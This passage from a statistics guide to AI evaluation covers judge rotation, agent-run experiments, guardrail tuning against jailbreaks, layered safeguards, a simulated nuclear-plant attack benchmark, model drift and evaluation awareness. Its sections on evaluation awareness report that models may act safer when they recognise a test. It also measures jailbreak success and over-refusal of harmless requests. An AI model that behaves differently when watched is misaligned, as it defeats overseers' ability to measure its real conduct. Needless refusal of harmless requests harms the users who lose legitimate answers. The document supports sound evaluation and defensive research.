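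Having all five judges score every answer removes their average differences, but takes five times as many judge calls. Zhu and colleagues instead assign judges in rotation, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. The next table compares ways to use five judge calls per question. The standard errors are for Llama 3.3 70B, calculated from the published variance components, excluding variation between questions. The last column covers all five models.

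| Plan | Standard error (10-point scale) | Winner differs from the panel's |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 0.71 | 51% |
| A random judge for each of five answers | 0.07 | 33% |
| Five judges score one answer | 0.08 | 27% |
| Five judges in rotation, one answer each | 0.06 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using several judges, and rotating them adds a little more at no extra cost. The remaining 20% is less worrying because the top two models were nearly tied, with panel averages of 8.75 and 8.72. A team should shuffle the questions before assigning judges, since otherwise one judge might get most of the questions on one topic. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

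Some teams repeat judge calls on the same answer because the judge's scores vary between calls. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, make a few calls for every answer to estimate how much its score varies, then use most of the remaining calls on the answers whose scores vary most. They report reaching the same worst-case error with about half as many calls.

Saha and colleagues aim to keep the error small for every answer, so they make the number of calls for each answer proportional to the variance of its score. This doesn't estimate the average over all answers any more precisely than an even split. Suppose two answers have scores with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the budget is 40 calls. Giving them 4 and 36 calls makes both variances 0.25, so the average of the two scores has variance (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. An even split gives (0.05 + 0.45)/4, which is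 also 0.125. Calls in proportion to the standard deviation, 10 and 30, give the lowest variance, 0.10. A team that wants an overall harmful-response rate should use that split, while a team deciding whether to release each answer might prefer the method of Saha and colleagues.

### 144 agent runs with no repeats

Sometimes each run is so expensive that the experimenter tries every combination once, without repeats. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design with two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Each agent received data from a group word game and had to build a model of how people played. The most expensive run took more than 70 minutes and cost more than $33.

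The experiment combined two agents, two tasks (predicting a player's next action or simulating a whole game), two ways of scoring each task, three levels of reasoning effort, three splits of the data and two amounts of training data. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 runs.

This design still averages out a lot of noise in the main effects, because 48 runs use each level of effort. But it can't show how much the result would change if the same agent repeated the same job, or whether higher effort makes results more consistent. It also can't separate noise from complicated interactions. He and colleagues fitted six coefficients to each group of 18 runs. The remaining 12 degrees of freedom provide the estimate of noise, which also includes any interactions between effort, data split and amount of data.

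Effort had little clear effect on the score each agent was trying to improve. The effect reached p = 0.029 in one of four conditions, which isn't significant at the threshold of 0.0125 corrected for four tests. He and colleagues also combined performance and cost into a utility score, which fell with effort in all eight groups. This fall partly follows from how the score is defined, since it subtracts cost and higher effort uses more computation. Median token use rose from 29,400 at the lowest effort setting to 91,600 at the highest for Claude Code, and from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex.

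Repeats would not have fixed another problem. All 18 Codex prediction runs with the full training data used an older prompt, and all those with less data used the new one. The effects of the prompt and the amount of data are aliased, so He and colleagues don't interpret that comparison as an effect of the data.

### Judging effects without replicates

For two-level designs without replicates, statisticians often judge effects against each other. Cuthbert Daniel proposed the *half-normal plot* for this in 1959. The experimenter sorts the effects by absolute size and plots each one against the size expected at that rank if all the effects were noise with a standard deviation of 1. Pure noise gives points near a straight line through zero, and the slope of the line is the standard error. Real effects lie above the line at the right-hand end.

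Russell Lenth published a numerical version in 1989. It uses the fact that the median size of normally distributed noise is about two thirds of its standard deviation, so multiplying the median by 1.5 gives an estimate of the standard error:

1. Calculate s₀ = 1.5 × the median size of all the effects.
2. Leave out every effect larger than 2.5s₀.
3. Calculate the *pseudo standard error*, PSE = 1.5 × the median size of the remaining effects.
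4. Multiply the PSE by a value from the t distribution with one third as many degrees of freedom as there are effects. For 15 effects, this value is 2.57.

The noise estimate made without replicates was far too high for Sengupta's sixteen combinations of training choices, and the calculation below shows why. The median of the 15 effects is 0.0092 nats, so s₀ is 0.0138 and the cutoff is 0.0345. The effects of experts, Muon and Gated DeltaNet exceed the cutoff and are excluded. The median of the other 12 is 0.0060, which gives a PSE of 0.0090 and a margin of 2.57 × 0.0090 = 0.023. Extra normalisation has an effect of 0.0194, which is inside the margin, so it looks like noise.

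The PSE is seven times the standard error of 0.0013 from the repeated runs, because ten of the 15 effects are real and the method treats the smaller real ones as noise. A half-normal plot would have the same problem, since the small interactions would set the slope of the line. Both methods rely on effect sparsity, which is a reasonable assumption for a screening experiment in which most factors do nothing, but less so when the experimenter chose every factor because it is likely to matter.

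Repeating even a few combinations gives an estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on this assumption. Running ten combinations twice provides ten degrees of freedom, and the ten extra runs would add 7% to an experiment with 144 runs.

### Runs that fail

Four of the 144 agent runs produced invalid simulators, and He and colleagues left them out. A valid simulator had to obey the rules of the game in at least 90% of its simulated games, for example by forming only words that a player's letters allowed. The four invalid simulators did so in 89.6%, 88.5%, 40.1% and 0.1% of games. The worst came from a run at maximum effort that cost $15.37, and the agent's own checks had indicated a strong result.

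All four failures occurred in the condition where the agent had to match how much each player's next word differed from the previous one. Effort reached p = 0.029 in the same condition. The clustering alone is weak evidence of a link between the condition and the failures. Only the 72 simulation runs could fail this check, and they cover two conditions, so four random failures would all fall in the same condition about 11% of the time. But a link is plausible, because an agent that concentrates on the differences between words may neglect the rules about letters.

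Leaving out failed runs only loses precision if failures are unrelated to the settings and to how good the result would have been. If failures are tied to a setting, leaving them out biases the comparison, as it could for the mountain car. Suppose ten low-effort runs all succeed and score 60 on average, while seven of ten high-effort runs score 70 and three fail. Among successful runs, high effort looks 10 points better. But if a failed simulator is worth nothing, the failures should be scored as 0, which lowers the high-effort average to 49, 11 points below low effort.

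Besides reporting the failure rate separately, a team can check how much the failures could change the other results by repeating the analysis twice, once with the worst plausible values for the missing scores and once with the best. If the conclusion changes, the successful runs alone don't support it. Two of the four failures here were close to the 90% limit, so the team should also try a slightly lower limit.

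Failures can also have a large effect on variance components. In the MMLU analysis, Messing excluded a fifth wording that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, which left many responses cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

Some runs fail for reasons outside the experiment, and it is reasonable to repeat them. Reveron-Fonseca repeated two runs with their original seeds, one after a planned restart of the computer and one after memory ran low. A memory failure can still depend on a setting, for example if larger networks run out of memory more often. Excluding such runs would bias the comparison between network sizes, but repeating them until they finish does not.

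## Choosing guardrail settings that block attacks without refusing too much

A system that refuses every request blocks every attack, so attack success alone can't decide how to set its guardrails. The team also has to measure how often harmless requests go unanswered, and improving one measure often worsens the other. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 combinations of guardrails around Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model whose weights stayed fixed. Four of the factors are optional passages in the system prompt:

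- JB1 tells the model to ignore attempts to bypass its safety rules.
- JB2 tells it not to play the role of an unsafe system.
- MW1 forbids malicious code in general terms.
- MW2 describes how to refuse requests for harmful code.

The fifth factor is a filter, which can be off, "mild" or "strict". When it is on, a classifier estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful, and the filter replaces the answer with a standard refusal if this probability is at least 0.5 (mild) or 0.8 (strict). The strict mode therefore blocks fewer answers than the mild one, despite its name.

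Each combination received 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests, and the same classifier judged the final answers. The published results omit one of the 48 combinations, but the 32 with no filter or the mild filter form a complete two-level experiment. The table shows the main effects from these 32 combinations on the share of exchanges judged harmful, in percentage points.

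| Factor | Malicious code | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild filter | −6.4 | −8.3 | −16.6 |
| JB1 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| JB2 | −3.6 | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| MW1 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| MW2 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −2.4 |

The standard error is about 1.1 points in the first column and 1.9 in the last, estimated from the scatter that the main effects leave unexplained. The filter clearly matters, and JB2 probably does. The two passages about malicious code had no clear effect on requests for it.

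These rates may not measure what their names suggest. Under the mild filter, every final answer is either the standard refusal or an answer that the classifier scored below 0.5. The paper doesn't state what threshold the classifier used to judge the final answers. If it was also 0.5, the classifier could have counted only refusals as harmful. It could score a refusal as harmful because it reads the request along with the reply. This would explain why exactly 45 of the 50 jailbreaks counted as successful in 14 of the 16 combinations with the mild filter.

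The last column would then be misleading too. Without a filter, the classifier flagged 39% of the exchanges with harmless requests, and the mild filter would have replaced all of those answers with refusals. The recorded rate fell to 23% because the classifier flags refusals less often than answers. So the filter could be refusing more than a third of harmless requests even though the recorded rate improved. A team should count refusals directly and use a separate judge.

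### Settings that no other setting beats

The recorded rates can still illustrate how to trade off competing measures. One setting *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, which here contains six of the 47 published combinations.

| Passages | Filter | Malicious code | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per prompt |
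|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JB1, JB2 | mild | 38% | 90% | 30% | 8.0 |
| JB2, MW2 | mild | 40% | 90% | 20% | 7.4 |
| JB1, JB2, MW2 | mild | 42% | 90% | 16% | 7.6 |
| JB1, JB2, MW1 | mild | 44% | 88% | 22% | 8.0 |
| JB2, MW1, MW2 | strict | 44% | 94% | 18% | 7.5 |
| JB2, MW2 | none | 46% | 96% | 32% | 7.2 |

The last two are on the frontier only because they are up to a quarter of a second faster than settings with better rates.

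To pick one setting, the team can score each one by adding the average success rate of the two kinds of attack to w times the refusal rate for harmless requests. Lower scores are better, and w sets how much refusals count. The first three settings score 64 + 30w, 65 + 20w and 66 + 16w. Of these, the first is best if w is below 0.1, the second if w is between 0.1 and 0.25, and the third if w is higher.

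The right weight depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of 10,000 requests are attacks, one percentage point of attack success is one successful attack, while one point of false refusals is 99 legitimate requests refused. If the team considers a successful attack as bad as 1,000 false refusals, w is 99/1,000, or about 0.1. Leaving out running time, Abdulkadir's weights amount to w = 0.125, which makes the second setting better.

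Some settings on the frontier never have the lowest weighted sum of attack success and false refusals, whatever the weights. Suppose three settings have attack success rates of 10%, 22% and 30%, and false refusal rates of 30%, 22% and 10%, respectively. The second setting never has the lowest sum, but it is the only one that keeps both rates below 25%. A team with firm limits on the two rates should apply those limits directly instead of minimizing a weighted sum.

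Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, do this for a guardrail made up of a language model and a system prompt. They generate 20 candidate prompts and test them on attacks that were not used to write them. For each prompt, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of attacks it misses, and discard the prompt if this limit is above the allowed rate. From the remaining prompts, they choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs.

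Jawad and colleagues divide the permitted 10% risk of error by 20 to allow for testing 20 candidates. If a prompt misses none of m attacks, the upper limit r on its miss rate satisfies (1 − r)ᵐ = 0.1 for a single candidate and (1 − r)ᵐ = 0.005 for 20. Showing that the miss rate is at most 10% therefore takes 22 attacks when testing one candidate and 51 attacks per candidate when testing 20.

In one test with GPT-4o mini as the guardrail, a 10% limit on missed attacks led to a prompt that missed 6% of attacks and passed 84% of harmless inputs. Raising the limit to 30% led to a prompt that missed about four times as many attacks (25%) but passed only four percentage points more harmless inputs (88%). In four of twelve cases, none of the 20 candidate prompts qualified. A second procedure, which rewrites prompts in response to the results, found a qualifying prompt in all twelve. Neither guarantee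 covers new kinds of attack.

### What the automated search saved

Abdulkadir also searched the 48 combinations with Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose the settings for each new trial. He doesn't name the sampling method, but Optuna's default is the *tree-structured Parzen estimator*. This method sorts the finished trials by score and compares the settings in the best few with those in the rest.

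Suppose 20 trials are complete. The mild filter appears in four of the best five and in five of the other 15, so its ratio is 0.80/0.33 = 2.4. JB2 appears in three of the best five and nine of the others, so its ratio is 1. The program samples candidate values roughly as often as they appear in the best trials, then runs the ones with the highest ratios. The next trial will probably use the mild filter and may or may not use JB2. Like PED-ANOVA, the default version considers each setting separately, so it can miss interactions.

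The search ran 24 trials with ten prompts of each kind, or 720 prompts. Retesting the best five combinations on all 150 prompts added 750, for a total of 1,470, about a fifth of the grid's 7,200. Abdulkadir reports roughly a tenth, which matches the trials without the retests, and about an eighth of the grid's running time. The best trial combined jailbreak and malware passages with the mild filter. On the full prompt sets, this combination's results were close to the best in the grid or slightly better.

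This doesn't show that the search was better than picking combinations at random. Any 24 different combinations are half of the grid, and a random half has a 98% chance of including at least one of the best five. With only ten prompts, the standard error of the success rate for malicious code is about 16 points, much larger than the differences between the prompt passages, so the trials could barely rank them.

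### Continuous thresholds and on/off switches

*Response surface methodology*, which George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced in 1951, is a more systematic way to choose settings that can take any value, such as a filter's threshold. The experimenter fits a simple model in a small region, moves the settings in the direction that improves results, and repeats this until the response surface starts to curve.

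NIST's *Single response* gives an example from a chemical process. An engineer tests temperatures of 170 and 230 °C and reaction times of 150 and 250 minutes in all four combinations, plus five runs at the centre. With each factor coded from −1 to +1, the fitted yield is

yield = 40.6 − 1.3 × temperature + 11.1 × time

The yield rises fastest if the engineer changes the factors in proportion to their coefficients. A step of length 1 lowers the temperature by 3.5 °C and adds 50 minutes to the reaction time. The residual variation implies a standard error of about 3.6 for each coefficient, so the data support a longer reaction time but provide almost no information about the effect of temperature. The direction of the step depends on the ranges chosen for coding, because doubling a factor's range doubles its coefficient.

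The engineer uses the centre runs to check for curvature. They average 41.5 and the corners average 39.6, a small difference compared with its standard error of about 5, so the engineer can keep moving the settings. If the centre later differs clearly from the corners, a straight-line model is no longer adequate, and the engineer adds squared terms, which require at least three levels per factor.

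Suppose a team tests filter thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and gets combined costs of 14, 11 and 12. With x coded as −1, 0 and +1, the quadratic through these points is

cost = 11 − x + 2x²

Its minimum is at x = 1/4, a threshold of 0.525. With several thresholds, the point where the fitted surface is flat may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. The surface can also have a ridge, along which the response barely changes. NIST notes that a ridge can let an experimenter reduce cost without losing quality. It is better to fit separate surfaces to attack success and false refusals, since the team can then change the weights without new runs.

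This method doesn't suit on/off guardrails, because a passage is either in the prompt or not, with no setting in between. If a switch is coded as −1 and +1, x² = 1 at both levels, so its squared term can't be distinguished from the constant. Factorial experiments suit switches better. Abdulkadir's filter modes, however, are three values of one threshold, since having no filter is the same as setting the threshold above 1. A team could use a factorial experiment to find the two or three best combinations of passages, then fit a curve over the threshold for each combination.

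### The best of 48 noisy results

Suppose all 48 settings have a true harmful-response rate of 10%, and a team tests each on 100 fresh prompts. The chance that a particular setting gives four or fewer harmful answers is 2.4%. The chance that at least one of the 48 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.024)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.68

The lowest observed rate averages 4.0%, and the usual 95% interval for that rate, from 1.1% to 9.9%, would just exclude the true rate. This underestimate is called *selection bias*, or the winner's curse. Even with 1,000 prompts per setting, the lowest rate would average only about 8%.

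Testing the winner again on fresh prompts corrects this, because the new results played no part in the choice. They would average 10%. Repeating the original prompts isn't enough, because the setting may have won partly by happening to suit them.

If the settings really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard model in which the real share of the lead over the average candidate is

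s_true²/(s_true² + s_noise²)

Here s_true is the standard deviation of the true rates and s_noise is that of the independent measurement errors. If they are equal, half of the lead is real.

Abdulkadir's results contain a likely example of selection bias. He illustrates the effect of filtering with prompts that had no extra passages, where the strict mode lowered the success rate for malicious code from 48% to 38%. Across all 15 combinations of passages with results for both modes, the average drop was only 2.7 points.

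The same probably applies to the first setting on the frontier (JB1 and JB2 with the mild filter), which also scored 38%. The main effects, each based on all 32 runs, predict 42% for it. They predict 40% for the second setting (JB2 and MW2 with the mild filter), which is what it scored. The first setting's advantage on malicious code may therefore be luck.

Hu and Tang measured the bias in the scores of systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. When the systems used the same 16 test items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

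Confirmation runs correct the reported result but don't necessarily improve the choice. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a version on half of the items and accepting it only if it also did better on the other half. Over complete runs, this worked no better than accepting every apparent improvement. Splitting the items leaves fewer for finding the best candidate, so a team should budget for confirmation runs in addition to the search, not take them from it.

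### Safeguards tested alone and together

A team that has tested each safeguard separately may want to predict how the whole stack will behave. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared such predictions with measurements on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Their stack had seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for unusual text
- two probes that read the model's internal signals
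- a guard model that classifies requests and answers
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator that answers several slightly altered copies of a request and returns an answer of the majority type

The table shows refusals of 100 harmless requests and the success of an automated attack adapted to each setup.

| Setup | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
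| No safeguards | 8% | 74% |
| Guard model only | 26% | 3% |
| The other six | 82% | 57% |
| All seven | 83% | 2% |

Adding up the seven separate increases predicts that the full stack refuses 94% of harmless requests, but this sum counts a request more than once if several safeguards refuse it. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore counted the requests that at least one safeguard had refused on its own, which gave 60%. The full stack actually refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused on its own.

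They attribute the extra refusals to the system prompt and the aggregator, both of which change how the model answers. Running these two together without the other five safeguards would test this explanation. Predictions from separate tests also underestimated how often attacks succeed. For the six safeguards without the guard model, the predicted success rate was 47%, but the measured rate was 57%.

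A safeguard's effect can depend strongly on which others are in use. The guard model, for example, adds 18 points of false refusals when used alone but only one point when added to the other six safeguards. Adding those six to the guard model raises false refusals by 57 points and lowers successful attacks from nine in 300 to seven, a difference that could easily be chance. On these figures, the guard model alone is the better choice.

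But the guard model's 3% depends on the attack. 19% of attacks got through under a second automated method, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The other safeguards might add more protection against that method, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test the full stack against it.

### Settings that hold up across conditions

The model behind the guardrails can matter as much as the attack. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant, with five copies of a language model as operators. An attacker sent messages over several turns and succeeded if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

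Lee and colleagues varied whether the system had a stack of ten guardrails, whether it had a safety advisor run by the same model as the operators, and whether the plant started in normal operation or in an accident. They ran about 72 sessions per model for each of the eight combinations. On average, the guardrails lowered attack success by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

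The reversal is uncertain. If the sessions are independent, the standard errors are about 3.6 and 4.0 points, so the rise for Claude could well be zero. The most striking contrast comes from a single comparison, in normal operation with the guardrails on, where the advisor lowered attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT and raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude. Averaged over all conditions, the advisor lowered attack success by about 3 points for both models. Lee and colleagues used only one seed and recommend confirming the largest differences with more seeds.

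*Robust parameter design*, which the engineer Genichi Taguchi popularised, is meant for situations like this. It distinguishes *control factors*, which the team will choose in use, from *noise factors*, which it can control only in the experiment. For example, a plant operator can switch on an advisor but can't choose when an accident happens, and a company that sells guardrails can't choose which model its customers use.

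The method relies on interactions between the two kinds of factor. For a control factor x and a noise factor z, both coded from −1 to +1, suppose the response is

y = b₀ + b₁x + cz + dxz

A one-unit increase in the noise factor z then changes the response by c + dx. If c = 6 and d = −4, moving z one unit up or down shifts the response by 10 points when x is −1, but by only 2 when x is +1. If d were zero, no choice of x would make the system less sensitive to z.

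The experimenter runs every chosen combination of control factors under every noise condition, then compares their average and worst results. The next table shows this comparison for the control room, with the model and the starting condition as noise factors. The figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Guardrails | Advisor | GPT, normal | GPT, accident | Claude, normal | Claude, accident | Average | Worst |
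|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 26.4 | 23.6 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 32.3 | 40.8 |
| off | on | 18.1 | 40.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |
| on | off | 20.8 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| on | on | 1.4 | 29.2 | 43.1 | 33.3 | 26.8 | 43.1 |

Using both defences gives the lowest average, but most of that advantage comes from the 1.4% result. Its lead over the advisor alone is 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6. Judged by worst results, the advisor alone looks slightly better, but each of those results has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The data don't identify a robust setting, but they do show that it would be useful to repeat the last row with fresh sessions to test its 1.4% and 43.1% results.

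The attack is also a noise factor. In the experiment above, the attacker adapted to each model, and Claude lost a safety function more often than GPT (37.5% of sessions against 23.7%). When Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against both models, the order reversed (8.7% for Claude and 11.4% for GPT), although that gap could be chance. An attacker can choose the moment when the defences are weakest, so a team should judge each setting by its result under the most successful attack it can find, and use averages for conditions that nobody chooses.

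## When the model or the test changes during the experiment

An experiment with 16 or 32 runs can take weeks, and a company that hosts a model can change it during that time without changing the model's name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions that the models were supposed to refuse. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. With a popular jailbreak prompt added, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%. A team that tested one guardrail on GPT-4 in March and another in June could easily have attributed the drop to the second guardrail.

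GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones also fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and many readers took this as a sign that the model had got worse. However, every test number in the first version of the paper was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested both versions of the model on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had become less capable.

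The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from the revised paper, which uses equal numbers of primes and composites, but they don't refute the objection. About two thirds of the composites in the range tested are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% without checking for any other factors. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such numbers from their own test.

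The results for code were similar. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March programs.

*Drift* is a change over time in the system or the measuring instrument while the settings stay nominally the same. Updates or further training can change the system, and new scoring rules or a new judge can change the instrument. The system's reaction to being tested can also change.

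### Changes in the system

Users of a hosted model can request either a dated version or an *alias*, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of the versions their aliases currently pointed to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months. None of the companies gave outsiders a way to check that they were using the model described in its safety report. Providers can also change filters, system prompts and routing without changing the model's weights.

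*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in a test of long conversations in August 2025. In October, under the same name, it showed about ten times as much positive behaviour as negative. The August figures came from the benchmark's original tests, so a difference in procedure might explain some of the change. But ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two tests, which makes that explanation less likely.

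Further training can also change a model in ways that a test misses. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, as long as its reasoning was on. When reasoning was switched off, the model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A team that retrains a reasoning model between tests should therefore test it with reasoning both on and off.

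Before looking for drift, Kaplan compares two samples from the same model to see how much change comes from noise alone. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and June. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so noise explains little of the difference.

### Detecting a changed model

*Temperature* controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely token, but the same prompt can produce different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds intermediate results, the totals differ slightly, and this can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. Special software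 can prevent this. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), such software gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one small model but lowered the server's throughput by about 61.5%.

A single different answer is therefore poor evidence of a changed model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use near-ties to build a better test:

1. Send many very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and look only at the first token of each answer.
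2. Keep five prompts that produced more than one first token. At these prompts, two or more tokens are nearly tied.
3. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each token appears.
4. On every later day, send each prompt three more times.
5. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of every token and halve the sum. Average the result over the five prompts.
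6. Report a change if this average stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

Suppose that tokens X and Y each appeared in half of the reference answers. If the new answers are X, X and Y, the distance is (|2/3 − 1/2| + |1/3 − 1/2|)/2 = 0.17. If all three are X, it is 0.5. An unchanged model gives three identical answers to a prompt a quarter of the time, so this result on one prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed. An unchanged model would give three identical answers to all five prompts on the same day only about once in a thousand days.

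The test is sensitive because low temperatures magnify small differences. If token X's score exceeds token Y's by δ, and only these two tokens are in contention, the probability of X at temperature T is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−δ/T))

Raising δ from 0 to 0.05 increases p from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 *endpoints* (each a model as served by one provider) for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model with a different one. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. New hardware or software also triggers the test, and the test doesn't show whether the harmful-response rate has changed, so a positive result is a reason to repeat some safety tests.

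Some providers also return token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these to monitor 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of a change during a 16-day experiment is about 4%, compared with about 10% at the rate in the 23-day study. The risk depends heavily on the provider, since nine of the 37 changes were at Fireworks and none were at OpenAI.

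### Changes in the instrument

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in the calculation of its time horizons, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The models' recorded attempts were the same as before. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The old calculation included a penalty on β², which made the curves too flat. Suppose a model completes 80% of three-hour tasks. With β = 1, the formula gives a horizon of 12 hours, and with β = 1.2 it gives 9.5.

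The correction had less effect on earlier models. No task in the test takes longer than 30 hours, so the strongest models' horizons depend more on the assumed shape of the curve. Combining old and new figures could therefore give the wrong trend. METR also expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026. Recalculating every model's result with the same software version and set of tasks makes the figures comparable again.

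A hosted judge can also change during the experiment. A team can check for this by saving 100 answers from the first day and having the judge mark them again each day. The answers are fixed, so a systematic shift in the marks must come from the judge or its instructions. If the marks are stable but a repeated test of the same settings gives a different harmful-response rate, the system or its reaction to the test has probably changed.

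### Changes in the reaction to being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of requests when it doesn't recognise a test and 10% when it does. If it recognises 2% of test requests as tests, the measured rate is 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 10 = 29.6%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls by 3.7 points to 25.9%, although the model is no safer with real users.

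The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the effect on compliance depends on how the model interprets the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, across 37 open models, only one of 15 correlations between measures of awareness was statistically significant. A rise in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a change in the others.

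A team can report both the harmful-response rate and how often the model mentions being tested. It can also include prompts that closely resemble ordinary use. If the harmful-response rate falls only on prompts that look like tests, the model's awareness of being tested is a likely cause. Kaplan made a similar comparison and found at least as much drift on the most test-like questions as on the others.

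### A steady drift over sixteen days

Suppose a team tests all sixteen combinations of four factors, A, B, C and D, one per day, while the harmful-response rate rises by 0.5 points a day for unrelated reasons. Textbooks usually list the combinations in *standard order*, in which A changes every day, B every two days, C every four days and D only once, after day 8.

D is off on days 1 to 8 and on from day 9 to day 16. The average day is 4.5 in the first group and 12.5 in the second, so the drift alone gives D an effect of 8 × 0.5 = 4 points. The same calculation for every factor gives:

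| Factor | Days between changes | False effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 points |
| B | 2 | 1 point |
| C | 4 | 2 points |
| D | 8 | 4 points |

People often choose this order because some factors are hard to change. If D requires retraining the model, it is convenient to finish all the runs without D first, but this order gives the estimate of D's effect the largest error. If the provider updated the model once, between days 8 and 9, that estimate would include the whole effect of the update.

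A better analysis can't repair the damage. With each factor coded as −1 or +1, the day number is exactly

day = 8.5 + 0.5A + B + 2C + 4D

A steady drift is therefore aliased with the four main effects, so a regression that includes all four can't also estimate the drift. The team has to change the order of the runs to separate the drift from the main effects.

### Run order, blocks and reference runs

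The easiest remedy is to run the combinations in random order. The drift is then no more likely to distort one factor's effect than another's, but it still adds noise. In this example, the false effect averages zero over all possible orders and has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If replicates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a main effect rises from 0.75 to 1.4 points.

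*Blocking* removes most of this extra noise. The team divides the runs into short periods and balances every factor within each one. For example, a block of four days could contain these combinations, named by the factors that are on:

none, BC, ABD, ACD

Every factor is on twice and off twice in this block, so a difference between this block and the others cancels out of the main effects. Only the drift within the four days remains, and a random order inside the block spreads it over the factors. The drawback is that A and D always match in two of the four blocks, including this one, and always differ in the other two, so their interaction is aliased with differences between blocks. Two three-way interactions are also aliased with these differences. The team should assign the letters so that A and D are unlikely to interact.

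A team that expects a steady drift can instead choose an order that cancels it. *Optimal designs for mixed models in experiments based on ordered units* (2008) calls such orders *trend-free*. This is one for the sixteen combinations:

none, ABC, ABD, CD, ACD, BD, BC, A, BCD, AD, AC, B, AB, C, D, ABCD

The day numbers when A is on add up to 68, and so do the day numbers when it is off. The same holds for B, C and D. The false effects of 0.5 to 4 points move to the four three-way interactions, which are often small enough to ignore. But a sudden update can still bias the main effects.

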